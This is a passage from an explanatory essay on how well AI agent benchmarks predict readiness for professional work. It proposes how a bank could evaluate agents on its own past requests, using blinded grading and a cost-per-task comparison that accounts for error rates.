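The relevant finding for people who rely on benchmark scores is that agents could do the part of research that benchmarks usually score and still fail at the rest. A script can rarely check whether an agent chose the experiment that would settle a question, or gave up on an approach at the right time.

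### More delegation or readiness for the job

In its February 2026 review of the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, Epoch AI expects scores on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But it does not expect high-scoring agents to replace whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined, need little outside information and can be completed without knowing a company's policies or strategy. Professionals would instead hand more tasks to agents and spend more of their time planning, giving instructions and checking the results.

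The survey behind APEX-Agents allows a rough estimate of how much work would remain if agents did all the core activities perfectly. Those activities take up 47% of professionals' time, so 53% of the working week would remain if nobody checked the agents' work. If checking took a fifth of the time that the work used to take, about 62% would remain, which would still be a large change to the job.

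The review's main precedent is software, where coding agents have sped up programmers' work and led them to delegate more of it. But the review doesn't compare any score with an outcome at work, and its claim that scores track usefulness is a forecast. That forecast is now easier to test because scores have risen. The best APEX-Agents score was 30% when the review came out, and Mercor has since listed a score of 84.2%, though partly on clearer tasks. If the forecast is right, banks that use the newer agents should be delegating much more work than they were in February.

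Sun and colleagues expect more from Agents' Last Exam, writing that an agent that passes its tasks "demonstrates readiness to carry out sustained, economically valuable work" in the profession concerned. They think AI has succeeded on benchmarks without a comparable effect on industry because the benchmarks contained too little real, valuable work. They cite ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, as an example of how a widely used test can speed up progress, after which companies often start using the technology.

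ImageNet is good evidence that a benchmark can direct research. It is weaker evidence that passing a benchmark means a system is ready for a job, because companies still had to check separately whether image recognition worked on their own pictures.

A high score is better evidence that an agent is ready for work in fields where the job consists mostly of producing finished deliverables. An engineer who receives a complete specification, runs a simulation and returns the figures does much of what Agents' Last Exam tests. A corporate lawyer spends more time finding out what the client wants and responding when the other side changes its position, and an agent could pass every legal task without doing either. Agents' Last Exam uses longer and more complete pieces of work than GDPval, but in both, the agent receives a full request and has no one to talk to.

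Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore safer for most professions. Sun and colleagues could strengthen theirs by studying what happens when firms in one subfield spend a few months using an agent that passes nearly every task in that subfield. No agent in their published results is close to passing everything, so the readiness claim is still a prediction.

### Testing agents on a company's own past work

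A company can gather this evidence itself by testing agents on work it has already done, since it has records of that work and of what happened afterwards. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a public test close to this. It uses private code licensed from real companies, and the best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, completed 38.8% of its attempts. But it has only ten tasks, all from other companies, so a bank would learn more from testing agents on its own past requests.

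The bank should be a random sample from a complete list of recent requests. If managers choose the cases, they will tend to pick tidy ones that ended well. A random sample also includes requests that were vague, went badly or proved pointless. If a rare kind of work is especially risky, the bank can include extra cases of that kind, reported separately.

The bank then has to restore each folder to its state when the request arrived. A folder from last spring may contain the final presentation, with the price-to-earnings ratio on page four, and an agent that finds the ratio there hasn't shown that it can calculate it. An agent with web access can similarly look up the outcome of a public deal. The bank could avoid both problems by following Kirgis and colleagues and giving the agent new requests while the staff are still working on them.

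Graders should not know who produced each deliverable. Someone can put all the versions into the bank's template and remove names, file histories and leftover working files, much as METR removed debugging files before its review. After grading, the graders can try to guess which versions came from the agent. If they are usually right, the blinding failed, and their preferences may reflect what they think of AI. People who did not work on the case should do the main grading. The analyst who worked on it can check for subtle errors but will favour their own approach.

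Graders should assess the staff's original work in the same way. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of changes that their own projects had merged, and a bank's managers may reject a similar share of old memos. If they accept 70% of the analysts' work and 60% of the agent's, the agent is 10 percentage points below current practice rather than 40.

Acceptance alone leaves out what mistakes cost. For each way of working, the bank can estimate

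cost per task = running cost + wages for time spent + (chance of a missed error × cost of that error)

Suppose an analyst takes 1.4 hours per task at $100 an hour, and 0.5% of the analyst's replies contain a serious error that reaches the client and costs $5,000 to fix. The expected cost per task is $140 + $25 = $165. An agent costs $5 to run, and half an hour of checking adds $50, so it costs $55 before errors. It is cheaper than the analyst only if fewer than 2.2% of its checked replies contain such an error. Its expected cost per task is $105 at an error rate of 1% and $255 at 4%.

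No public benchmark score provides the figures needed for this calculation. The time spent checking depends on the bank's staff, the cost of an error depends on its clients, and the chance of missing one depends on both the agent and the person checking its work. An agent with a lower pass rate could be the better choice if its mistakes are easier to spot.

Rare errors are the hardest to measure. The bank would need to grade about 135 cases and find no serious errors to be 95% confident that the serious error rate was below 2.2%. A bank that cannot grade that many should keep a person checking the agent's work and record the errors that turn up in use.

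Old cases also can't show what happens when an agent asks a client a question, or how staff behave once they are used to the agent. Staff may check its answers less carefully after a month of good ones. To measure these effects, the bank could randomly assign incoming requests to analysts with or without the agent, then compare total hours and later corrections. If staff chose which requests to give the agent, they would probably pick the ones it was likely to get right.
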